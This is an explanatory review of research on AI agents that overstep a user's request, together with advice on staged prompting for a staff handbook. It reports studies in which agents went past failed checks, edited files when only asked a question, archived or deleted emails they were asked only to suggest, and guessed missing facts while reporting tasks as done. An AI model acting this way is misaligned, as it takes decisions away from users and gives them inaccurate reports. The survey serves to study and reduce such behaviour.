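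Across the benchmark, models correctly reported the value that should have stopped them in 272 no-go decisions, but took the wrong route in 201 of these. Similarly, models writing research proposals in DriftBench could restate a constraint accurately while breaking it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) also found that small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, recognised that their tools were returning useless results but rarely stopped using them. It recommends having the surrounding software enforce a stopping rule instead of relying on the prompt.

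The 19% figure makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. The ordinary instructions for the circuit-board task include a question about whether the reject rate has held steady, so a model that calculates it is partly doing what the user asked. The scoring also counts any forbidden analysis as an error, even if the model disregards the result in its final report. Quality-control experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the models estimated that the models acted on invalid evidence in their reports at 47% of no-go decisions (interval 31% to 61%).

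A model that sketches all six parts of the handbook in its reasoning step but sends only the outline would fail under the strict scoring, even though the owner would have little to complain about except the cost of the extra tokens.

### What permission to stop changed

Peng and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions to tell the models that a project ending at a failed check counts as complete, that continuing past a failed check earns nothing, and that "a report that stops early is not penalised for being short". The paragraph didn't name any checks or thresholds. The table shows the share of correct decisions for seven of the models. The go columns cover all go decisions, including those at forks without a no-go version.

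| Model | No-go, ordinary | No-go, permission added | Go, ordinary | Go, permission added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21% | 42% | 79% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21% | 38% | 81% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 25% | 78% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 23% | 79% | 77% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 10% | 17% | 77% | 78% |

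GPT-6 Astra improved by far the most on no-go decisions, but it also began to stop or change course where it should have continued. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on no-go decisions. In the circuit-board task, only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stopped at the right point. Claude Opus 5 cut its unnecessary analyses from eight to one, while GLM-5.3 went from eight to twelve.

The benchmark has 52 no-go decisions and 248 go decisions. Astra therefore got about 29 more no-go decisions right and about 37 more go decisions wrong, so it made slightly fewer correct decisions in total. Its overall benchmark score, which also penalises unnecessary analyses, still rose from 0.662 to 0.717. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. In these projects, an agent that stops too early leaves a question about the factory unanswered. In staged drafting, the owner can fix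 a needless stop by typing "go on", but a missed stop may leave them with six parts built on the wrong plan. The trade therefore suits staged drafting better than the factory projects, at least until the model starts asking for approval in the middle of every part.

In a follow-up with 16 pairs of tasks, the average number of forks Astra got right in both versions rose from 2.3 to 10.0. Stopping more often can't explain this increase, because a model that had only become more hesitant would have gained on one version of each pair and lost on the other. Rewording the permission made almost no difference to Astra. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the researchers included because it had responded least to the permission, still got fewer than two of the 16 pairs right with it.

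The researchers also tried a rule against going ahead with an analysis if its precondition has failed. The rule listed the usual preconditions but didn't mention permission or scoring. DeepSeek's no-go accuracy rose by 25 points to 44%, and its go accuracy hardly changed. Astra's go accuracy fell by 42 points, while its 12-point gain on no-go decisions could be due to chance. An instruction that helps one model can therefore make another stop much too often.

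Astra responded much better when the instructions promised credit for stopping, which fits the argument that training on single replies gives models little credit for it. But the permission paragraph combined that promise with guidance on when to stop, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

A smaller test suggests that it helps to tell models what they must not do when a limit isn't met. Three GPT models worked on biology tasks with instructions that gave each rule and what was forbidden if it wasn't met. They made 62 of 72 no-go decisions correctly, far better than in the industrial tasks, though the tasks differed in other ways too. The researchers then removed the prohibitions but kept the numerical thresholds. At one decision point in a genetics study, the groups' ancestry differed too much for the agent to compare them. The models got this right in four of six first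 attempts with the full instructions and in none of six with only the thresholds.

Six attempts are too few to rely on. Still, a model told "I need to approve the outline" has to infer that it should wait before writing the parts, which "don't write any of the parts until I approve the outline" makes explicit.

### Questions taken as instructions

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, released in November 2026, describes another test, in which researchers cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through. A second model continued each session for up to three more exchanges, playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's tools. In the "only questions" scenario, the user asked things like how to deploy a program or why part of it was slow, and never asked for a change.

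A judge model checked whether the agent edited, created or deleted any files while answering a question. Kimi K3 did so in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. The agents had standing instructions to make the smallest change that would accomplish the user's request, and answering a question normally requires no change.

The agents tended to treat questions as requests for changes. When the user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek built it and replied that it was fully feasible. In another session, the user asked why Kimi had chosen its way of handling failures and whether it would create a duplicate task. Kimi agreed with both implied criticisms, edited three files and added a further change that the user hadn't requested. In a third, Kimi wrote in its reasoning that the message was a question but "might be inviting a solution", then edited the file.

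That reading has some basis, since the sessions came from users who had let an agent write all their code, and some of them would probably have welcomed a fix. But a user who asks why something works as it does may be deciding whether to change it, and an agent that edits the file straight away has made that decision for them.

The rates depend on what counts as a change. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on seven of ten sessions. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments, notes or similar text, which the reviewer didn't consider a real change. By the reviewer's standard, only about 55% of the flagged sessions would count, though an estimate based on ten sessions is very rough.

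The judge's stricter standard is more useful for document drafting, because the text is the product. If the owner asks "why is the part on leave so long?", a good answer might be that the part covers three kinds of contract. A model that shortens it right away may remove something the owner would have kept after hearing the reason.

### Stating the scope explicitly

The owner could try to prevent such surprises by writing down what the model may and may not do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents* (May 2026). They gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and recorded whether the agents did anything outside the task, such as deleting an old backup. The first experiment used 76 pairs of prompts that were identical except that one prompt in each pair stated what the user had consented to.

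All the agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent software, which can also run other companies' models. The table shows how often the agents acted outside the scope.

| Model | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The increase from 0.0% to 17.1% is for GLM-4.6, but all three models overstepped much more often without the statement. Nothing else in the prompts changed, so this is good evidence that the statement caused the difference in these scenarios.

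However, the researchers chose these scenarios by hand and treat the result as an upper limit on the effect. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, they also varied the style of the prompt, the files in the folder and the opportunities to overstep. GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of scenarios with no statement of scope and 11.8% of those with an explicit one. The 2.6-point gap could easily be due to chance. Results from the smaller set were also unstable, since MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in another.

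Stating the limit explicitly therefore seems worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. It probably helps most when the limit isn't obvious from the request. The owner's "outline first" already states a limit, so repeating it in a separate list of permissions may add less than the 76 pairs suggest.

The software around the model appeared to matter even more. In the larger set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, another coding tool. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands' design, which is meant to ask before continuing. But they turned off interactive confirmation in every tool they tested, so other differences, such as the tools' standing instructions, may explain part of the gap.

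### Inferring limits or matching stated ones

Qu and colleagues argue that when a prompt states the scope, an agent checks its actions against the text instead of inferring the limits. If so, a model might stop after the outline when told "do not write the parts yet" but keep writing when the request only implies that it should stop.

The results don't settle whether the agents inferred the limits or only matched stated ones. Without a statement of scope, they still stayed within the limits in roughly 80% to 85% of the paired scenarios, which would be surprising if they could only match stated limits. In some of those runs, though, the agent may have stayed in scope only because it had no reason to touch anything else. The agents did better with a statement, but a careful human assistant would also make fewer mistakes if told which files to leave alone, so the improvement doesn't prove that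 the agents were only matching text.

DMAIC-Bench is a better test of inference, because the permission paragraph didn't say which results counted as failures. GPT-6 Astra had to work that out from the data, and its gain on the paired forks shows that it often did. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved substantially only when the instructions listed the preconditions. Models evidently differ in whether they can apply a general instruction to cases it doesn't name.

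In the "only questions" scenario, the user never says "don't change anything", so the model has to infer that limit. GPT-5.6 Terra respected it in 94 of 100 sessions and Kimi K3 in 69. An owner who doesn't know how well a model infers limits is safer stating them, even if they seem obvious.

### Acting beyond what the user authorised

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work that is closer to the handbook case. A user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages. The user loses nothing important, just as the handbook owner may find nothing wrong with the six parts, but in both cases the model has made a decision that the user meant to make.

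Users report that agents exceed their instructions in everyday work. One study built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of this behavior and ran each task with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent systems. Agents took at least one action the user had not authorized in 1,315 of 6,864 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations.

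This doesn't mean that agents overstep in a fifth of ordinary tasks, because the researchers designed every task around a limit that an agent might cross, and 118 tasks contain malicious text meant to mislead it. But the judge checked only for the violations specified in advance for each task, so it may have missed others.

Zhang and colleagues identify unclear requests as one of the causes in their cases, including requests that state a goal but not where to stop. More reasoning didn't help overall: the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The choice of agent system also made little difference. The averages for the three systems, including OpenHands, ranged from 18.1% to 19.7%, so the large advantage that Qu and colleagues found for OpenHands doesn't hold for every kind of task.

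Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent system, the reasoning effort and the kind of work. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often on tasks where the limit was easier to notice, so asking may not have caused the lower rate.

In 313 of the runs where an agent overstepped, it also asked the user a question at some point. In 214 of those runs, it asked only after its first unauthorised action. This is similar to a model sending a whole handbook and then asking whether the outline is all right.

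## Trials of staged prompting

An owner who can't rely on the model to stop after the outline can ask for the outline alone and request the parts later. Whether this staging helps depends on how the model receives the stages.

### Three ways to stage a request

The owner can put every stage in one prompt, telling the model to write the outline, wait for approval, and then write each part in 300 words. The whole job is in the model's context from the start, and only its training to follow the instruction to wait keeps it from doing everything at once.

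In a conversation, the owner asks for the outline, approves it, and then asks for one part at a time. While the model writes the outline, its context contains no request for the parts, though it may predict one, since people who ask for a handbook outline usually want the handbook too. By part three, the context also includes the outline, the first two parts and any drafts the owner rejected.

Software can instead send each stage as a separate request and leave out the rest. For part three, the request might include only the facts about the firm, the heading and the required topics. Only this arrangement makes skipping ahead impossible, because the model never receives the later instructions and the software doesn't request any part until the owner has approved the outline. The guarantee weakens if the software includes the full outline to keep the parts consistent, because the model could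 then add part four to part three. An owner without such software can do much the same by opening a new chat for each part and pasting in only what that part needs.

Developers call feeding one prompt's output into the next *prompt chaining*. Most trials compare chained prompts with a single prompt and score the finished text. They test whether staging improves the text, but not whether it stops models from writing later stages early, because they don't count how often that happens.

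### Early trials

In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) had 20 people at a software company write either a friendly review of someone's presentation skills or a set of French flashcards. Each person did the task twice with the same language model, once in a single text box and once with a chain of steps. The chain for the review listed the speaker's problems, suggested fixes for each and combined them. Two raters who didn't know which version was which preferred the chained results in 85% and 80% of pairs.

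Participants could correct each intermediate result before the next step used it, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from smaller prompts and how much from checking along the way. The handbook owner wants both benefits. But with chaining, four participants lost track of how a change to one step would affect the final result.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?*, had GPT-4 draft, criticise and revise summaries of 100 news articles without human intervention. They tested a separate prompt for each step and a single prompt listing the same steps. A GPT-4 judge compared the summaries from each method with summaries that GPT-4 had written in one step. Those from separate prompts won 77 comparisons and lost 9, while those from the single prompt won 53 and lost 18.

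Length may explain part of the difference, because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer text. The chained summaries were 54% longer than the one-step ones, while the single-prompt summaries were 29% longer. The judge also found more irrelevant material in the chained summaries than in the one-step ones in 42 comparisons, and less in 19. When two postgraduate students compared 30 pairs of GPT-4's revised summaries, they preferred the chained version in 14 and the other in 8, a difference that could be due to chance.

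The researchers suspect that a model writes a weaker draft when the same prompt also asks for a revision. GPT-3.5's revised summaries from the single prompt won 12 of 100 comparisons, no more than its unrevised first drafts from the chained prompts. GPT-4's drafts showed no such weakness. If the suspicion is right for some models, those models may write only a perfunctory outline when the same prompt also asks for six finished parts.

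Plan-then-write methods apply chaining to long documents. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called AgentWrite because the models it tested rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words. In response to one prompt, the model plans a main point and a word count for each paragraph. It then writes one paragraph per prompt, and each prompt includes the original request, the whole plan and the text so far.

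On requests for 4,000 words or more, AgentWrite raised GPT-4o's length score from 5.6 to 86.8 out of 100 and its quality score from 85.3 to 87.5. On requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words, the length score rose from 65.5 to 77.3, but the quality score fell from 93.0 to 90.2. The researchers didn't use AgentWrite for shorter texts, which GPT-4o could already write in one reply. The 1,800-word handbook would have been one of these. Newer models can write several times as much in one reply, so length is no longer a strong reason to split up a document.

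Later work moved the planning inside a single reply. The prompt in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) has the model plan in its reasoning and settle any ambiguity by asking itself clarifying questions. The owner would get a planned handbook without approving the plan. This kind of planning doesn't reliably control length either. In *Plan-and-Write* (2025), five of six models wrote stories further from the requested length when prompted to plan first, although planning seemed more useful for summaries.

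### Recent trials

The largest controlled comparison, *SWE-IF*, gave 31 models programming problems that each came with five extra instructions, such as a maximum line length. In one condition, the model received everything in a single prompt. In the other, it first wrote a complete program, then received the instructions one at a time and revised the program after each.

On everyday programming tasks, editing over several turns raised the share of tasks with every instruction met by 3 to 4.5 points on average. On contest problems, the gain was about 8 points. But editing also broke more programs. With five instructions, the share of everyday tasks that passed their functional tests fell by 9.3% relative to the original prompt, compared with 5.8% in a single pass. Individual models differed a good deal, as these results for everyday tasks with five instructions show:

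| Model | All instructions met, one pass | All instructions met, editing | Functionality lost, one pass | Functionality lost, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.4% | 48.5% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 30.2% | 44.0% | 2.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 35.3% | 42.9% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.7% | 21.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 46.8% | 42.1% | −2.1% (a gain) | 3.8% |

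This is a good test of revising in stages, but the handbook owner wants to write in stages. In the owner's case, the same test would mean receiving all six parts at once and then asking for one change at a time, for example a friendlier tone and then shorter sentences.

Two trials used tasks closer to report writing, but their evidence is much weaker. In *Prompt Chaining in Practice*, Lazarev (2025) generated a digest of a month's education research. A single prompt failed in three of six runs, twice because the model summarised the themes but never combined them into a report. The three-prompt chain succeeded, but Lazarev ran it only once, and a chain that failed half the time would have had an even chance of passing. The single prompt and the chain also asked for somewhat different texts. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a system that reviews scientific papers with three prompts in sequence.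 Merging them into one lowered its accuracy on a test with 497 papers by only about 3.5%.

*A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (Dhingra, Menon and Antony, 2026) describes a case much like the handbook. The team used GPT and Claude models to write 15 technical specifications for a wholesale distributor, and people checked the work after each of six stages. The prompts limit the model to the first two sections and include lines such as "Wait for confirmation before proceeding". Writing took 300 hours, compared with 793 by hand.

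Those figures compare staged prompting with human writing. The team had tried single prompts first and found that the model silently skipped sections, but didn't measure how often. The team also didn't report whether the models followed the instructions to wait. Even with staged prompting, the documents contained only 89% of the required sections and subsections on average, and reviewers accepted 74% of the content unchanged. The reviewers had written the manual versions of the same documents and knew which ones were generated.

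In *CA-RAG*, Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026) had three small open models write data-sharing agreements one section at a time. Every version of their system wrote each section independently, so the trial can't show whether this beats writing the whole agreement at once. It does compare what to put in each section's prompt. With only relevant source passages, the agreements covered 75.9% of the required clauses. Adding requirements for the section raised coverage to 78.7%, and also using them to choose the passages gave 77.8%. Both gains are small, and over a fifth of the required clauses were still missing.

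Staging also can't supply facts that the owner never gave. Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026), in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, tested a system that answers tenders in six stages and lets people correct intermediate results at three points. An LLM judge rated its answers at least as good as the firm's own on 40 of 55 sections. Of the 70 gaps the judge found in the other 15, 48 involved information that the system didn't have. On another tender, an editor started from the system's draft, and only 7.9% of its answer text remained in the submitted version.

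### Complete requests and piecemeal information

The gains from staging can be reconciled with the finding by Laban and colleagues that scores fell when a task arrived in several messages. Their first messages left out facts that the answer depended on. A good request for an outline contains everything the model needs to write it, so later messages add work without invalidating what the model has already done.

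In a small study, *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026), replies also scored higher when the user gave the information at the start. Across four everyday tasks and three chat assistants, prompts that stated the context and format scored 7.50 out of 8, compared with 6.67 when the user supplied the missing details in a second message and 5.67 for bare prompts. The scorers had run the prompts themselves, so they knew which kind of prompt had produced each reply.

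Complete instructions don't prevent every error, though. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five research agents revised long reports in response to simulated feedback. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes, but they also damaged 16% to 28% of the content that earlier drafts had covered. Even requests that concerned only formatting caused damage. More careful prompts and a separate agent for revisions didn't fix the problem.

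*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that models damaged documents over a series of 20 edits, even though each instruction was complete and each edit took place in a fresh session. A cluttered conversation can't have caused that damage, so repeated rewriting itself seems to be harmful.

The results make more sense if we consider separately whether each request is complete and whether the model has to change its earlier work.

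| Trial | Complete requests? | Earlier text changes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split instructions, Laban and colleagues | No | Yes | Scores 39% lower |
| *SWE-IF*, editing | Yes | Yes | More instructions met, more programs broken |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Most edits made, 16–28% of earlier content damaged |
| Translation in instalments, Laban and colleagues | Yes | No | No loss |
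| AgentWrite | Yes | No | Overall quality almost unchanged (91.8 to 91.6) |

Staging did little harm when each request was complete and the model only had to add text, as when an owner approves an outline and then asks for one new part at a time. But this pattern comes from comparing different tasks and models, and none of these studies varied both factors on the same document.

It also leaves some results unexplained. With editing, the share of everyday tasks in *SWE-IF* on which GPT-5 met all five instructions rose by 14 percentage points, while Claude 4 Opus's share fell by nearly 5. On contest problems, five of the seven leading models kept more of their code's functionality when they edited over several turns, the reverse of the result for everyday tasks. Nobody has shown why. DriftBench adds another complication, because its models had the full brief from the start and still broke constraints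 when later messages asked for a stronger proposal.

### What staging costs in quality

Documents written in pieces tend to repeat themselves. AgentWrite's texts sometimes restated earlier paragraphs and often added summaries, even though every prompt told the model not to repeat what it had already written. A handbook written this way might explain the booking system three times, under hours, leave and pay. Asking for one part at a time can therefore bring back some of the unwanted length.

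The pieces may also fit together less well. AgentWrite raised GPT-4o's scores for breadth and depth by 5% but lowered those for coherence and clarity by 2%. When the software requested all the paragraphs in parallel, so none could draw on the others, coherence fell by 6%. The tender system writes related answers in order within one chat to keep terms and figures consistent.

One compromise is to pass on summaries, which keeps the prompt short. The writing system in *RH-RAG* (2026) gives the model one or two sentences about the previous section and a running summary of the document. But a summary can lose details that matter. If the summary of a section on working hours omits that night shifts start at 10 p.m., the section on pay may start the night rate at 9 p.m.

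Errors in an approved outline can also carry forward. Suppose the owner approves an outline without noticing its assumption that everyone works days. Each later prompt then presents that assumption as settled. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) makes this criticism of outline-based story writing and adds that a rigid outline makes later revisions harder. It is less clear how often errors carry forward. Yu and colleagues cite one study in which detection of a planted falsehood fell from 72.0% to 50.9% along a chain of four agents, and another in which longer chains reduced fabrication but also factual accuracy.

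A good outline doesn't guarantee a good document. In *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, Song (2026) ranked seven writing methods by their outlines and again by their finished texts, and found only a moderate correlation between the two rankings. The evidence is thin, because the study scored few finished texts and used the same model to write and judge them. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), later chapters followed the plan less closely than earlier ones, and much of the planned content was missing. A document with six short parts has less room to drift from its plan than a book does, but part six is still worth checking against the outline.

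### A staged request for the handbook

Nobody has tested the following request as a whole, and the evidence for some lines is much better than for others. To get the outline, the owner could write:

1. "We are a firm of 40 people, and half of us work nights. I need a staff handbook in six parts." Laban and colleagues' results are the main reason to state such facts at the start. Ordinary sentences are probably best. When Yu and colleagues converted their instructions for a tender from prose into nested XML, a markup format, the number of answers that properly addressed the question fell from 23 of 31 to 15.
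2. "Send me only an outline, with a heading, two topics and a word limit of 300 for each part." AgentWrite's plans paired content with word counts in the same way, and GPT-4o came much closer to the requested length on long texts.
3. "Where you don't know something about the firm, write 'to be confirmed'." Dhingra and colleagues had models leave placeholders for content they couldn't yet supply, which gave reviewers a list of gaps to fill. They didn't test this separately.
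4. "Don't write any of the parts until I approve the outline." Tests of agents suggest that explicit limits help, though not reliably. If the model ignores this one, the owner can leave the six parts out of the next prompt.

After correcting the outline, the owner opens a new chat for each part. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better with a full list of instructions in a fresh conversation than at the end of a long one. For the part on leave, the owner could write:

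5. "Here are the facts about the firm, the approved outline and the parts I have accepted so far." AgentWrite's texts were more coherent when the model could see what it had already written.
6. "Write only the part on leave, in at most 300 words. It must cover how to book leave and what happens to unused days." In CA-RAG, stating a section's requirements in its own prompt slightly increased the share of required clauses that the agreements covered.
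7. "Don't repeat or change the earlier parts." AgentWrite's similar instruction didn't prevent all repetition, and careful prompts didn't stop Chen and colleagues' agents from damaging earlier content. The owner should therefore keep the accepted parts in a separate file and paste in only the new one.

Once all six parts are in the file, the owner can ask for one last check:

8. "List any contradictions or repetition between the parts, but don't rewrite anything." The list may miss some problems, but the owner can fix the ones it finds by hand without putting the accepted text through another rewrite.

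## Trials of assistants that ask before they write

A good staged request states the facts that the document depends on, but the handbook's owner may not know which facts those are. Someone who has run a night shift for years may not realise that a model will write as if everyone works days. The assistant could find out by asking, but every question takes some of the owner's time, so asking only helps if the answer prevents a mistake that matters more than the lost time.

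### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule is to ask when

chance of a wrong assumption × cost of redoing the work > cost of the question

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of assuming the wrong shift pattern. If it does, the owner loses 15 minutes having the affected parts rewritten and rereading them. Answering a question takes one minute. Guessing loses the owner an average of 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 minutes, so asking saves 3.5 minutes. With these times, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above one in 15, or about 7%.

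Now suppose the owner wants a subject line for the email announcing the handbook. The model may again have a 30% chance of misjudging what the owner wants, but asking for another subject line takes only 20 seconds. Guessing therefore adds six seconds on average, nine fewer than a question that takes 15 seconds to answer.

The rule assumes that the answer removes the error completely. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version from decision theory:

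value of a question = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result of acting now

To estimate the first term, the agent works out the best action after each possible answer and weights the results by how likely each answer is. It asks only if the question's value is greater than the burden on the user. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same text, as when the agent asks when the firm was founded but the handbook won't mention it. If the model would still get the shifts wrong 10% of the time after hearing the answer, the expected loss falls from 4.5 minutes to 1.5, so the question is worth three minutes. *CATWAY* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to instructions for robots, also counts the loss from errors that remain after the answer.

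Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate these quantities while guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online from vague requests. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. However, the questions had a limited set of possible answers, and the researchers set the penalty for asking each one, whereas a model drafting a handbook has to guess how much the owner minds being interrupted.

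The best time to ask depends on what is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each of 84 agent tasks and supplied it at a fixed point during the work. On one benchmark, agents that never learned the goal solved 40% of the tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. Agents with full instructions from the start solved 80%. Agents solved 78% when they received the goal a tenth of the way through, but only 50% when they received it 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, receiving the goal no longer helped.

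Information about which data to use kept its value for longer. But agents that received it 90% of the way through did worse than agents that never received it (25% against 33%). Some of these groups contained only a few tasks, and on a coding benchmark even very late information about a constraint was better than none. The results still suggest that a model should ask what the handbook is for before writing the outline, but can wait to ask about the number of days' leave until it reaches that part.

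In a trial by the same researchers, three models could ask questions at any point, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By the time the first two asked, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value.

### Noticing ambiguity without asking

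A model may fail to ask because it doesn't notice that anything is unclear, or because it notices and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which people had labelled ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Each model answered the questions and, separately, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

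Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but when asked to answer, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards replies that people find helpful and gives models little reason to point out that a question is unclear. Their explanation fits the argument that scoring each reply on its own discourages waiting for the user, but the experiment didn't vary the training.

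Most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at recognising ambiguity than their results on the ambiguous questions suggest. Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous may prompt it to look for a second meaning. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

Under the decision rule, it is often reasonable to answer questions like these without asking first. One sentence naming the actress in each film takes less of the user's time than a question would. A better criticism is that a model may answer for one film without saying there are others. The case for asking is stronger with YapBench's nearly empty prompts, because several paragraphs about "42" are unlikely to help anyone.

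In the same study, giving the models background passages made them ask even less, although the passages couldn't show which meaning the user had in mind. A model that receives a folder of company policies might likewise treat an unclear request as settled. The models also rarely attributed ambiguity to scope, while people often did. Su and Cardie use "scope" to mean the level of detail, such as whether "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" calls for a continent, a front or a single battle. A request to "cover leave" in a handbook can be unclear in much the same way, since it could mean a paragraph or five pages.

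### Tasks that require asking

Failing to ask matters more when only the user has the information. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) tested 12 recent models as assistants with access to simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. In one task, the user wants to reschedule a family dinner but hasn't given the new time, and no email or calendar entry contains it. The assistants had instructions to search the apps first and ask the user for anything they couldn't find. A simulated user answered direct questions but volunteered nothing.

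The researchers ran 100 such tasks three times with each model in five agent systems, for 18,000 attempts. The agent finished without consulting the user in 29.5% of attempts. Of those, 4.7% succeeded, compared with 50.5% of the attempts in which the user replied. The few successes without a reply usually came from a default that happened to be right or a hint in the apps.

The results show that many agents will guess even when their instructions tell them to ask and the missing fact is essential. Nearly half of the attempts still failed after a reply. The figures don't show how often assistants should have asked in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks to require asking and kept only those that a strong reference model had failed without help.

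GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. These rates count any message that got a reply, whether or not it contained a useful question. Of the 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5 that the researchers read, 22 contained a request for the missing information. In some of the others, the model had guessed a value and reported the task as done.

The agent system could also affect whether a model asked. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls per run in an agent system called OpenClaw, searching for information only the user had. In a simpler system, it asked the user and got the answer. A model with access to the firm's files might similarly spend a long time looking for a night-shift policy that nobody has written down.

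### Rewarding the whole conversation

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ask questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, compared this with training a model to consider how its reply would affect the rest of the conversation. For each possible reply, a second model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward was the average over these simulated conversations of

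task result + interactivity − penalty for tokens

The task result measured how close the conversation came to the user's goal, and an LLM judge scored interactivity. Under this reward, an outline scores higher if it leads to a better handbook.

In the document task, the simulated user wanted an article like one from the website Medium but at first gave only a rough description. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and scored the result with BLEU, which measures how much wording two texts share. PPO and DPO in the table are standard training methods.

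| Assistant | BLEU score | Tokens written per conversation | Interactivity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 2,490 | 46 |
| Original model, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 2,180 | 62 |
| Trained with PPO | 38.5 | 2,000 | 78 |
| Trained with DPO | 36.8 | 2,000 | 92 |

The trained models wrote about a fifth less than the original model, and their articles were somewhat closer to the target. Some of this is unsurprising, because the reward penalised tokens and included the interactivity score. BLEU is a crude measure of a document, since a good article can share few phrases with the target.

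Models trained with rewards based only on the current reply did worse on all three measures, even when the reward had the same components. This is the most direct evidence that single-reply rewards discourage useful questions, although it comes from one small model and a simulated user.

An example from their programming task shows how asking first can keep a model from doing more than the user requested. A user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The original model also converted everything to lower case and removed common words such as "the", which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked how the user wanted the text processed. The original model's response scored higher when the reward was based on the helpfulness of the single reply, but the question scored higher when the reward was based on the whole conversation.

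Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. People using the trained assistant finished 10.4% faster than those using the original model and 15.6% faster than those using the model told to ask questions. The ratings differed less, with the trained assistant scoring 0.12 points out of 10 above the best alternative for document quality and 0.14 above it for the interaction, according to Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a summary for general readers.

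The assistant that had merely been told to ask was the slowest of the three. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Someone using the trained assistant also had to repeat information, so training didn't fully solve this problem.

The model also did not learn to ask only when necessary. On a separate set of questions about short texts, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

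### Rewarding useful questions

In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded an assistant directly for its questions. They used writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields, such as planning mathematics lessons for seven-year-olds. The assistant received the goal and the relevant facts, but not the recommended procedure or the required format and sections. It could ask a simulated user up to five questions before GPT-4o wrote the document. A question earned a point if its answer drew on any of the hidden information.

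The score was the share of required items that the finished document covered. With questions from the original Qwen2.5-7B, documents scored 0.50. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate example conversations, lowered the score to 0.46, while reinforcement learning with the new reward raised it to 0.65. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered GPT-4o's score, from 0.51 to 0.47. Rewarding questions that uncovered information apparently taught the models more than training them to imitate conversations that contained good questions.

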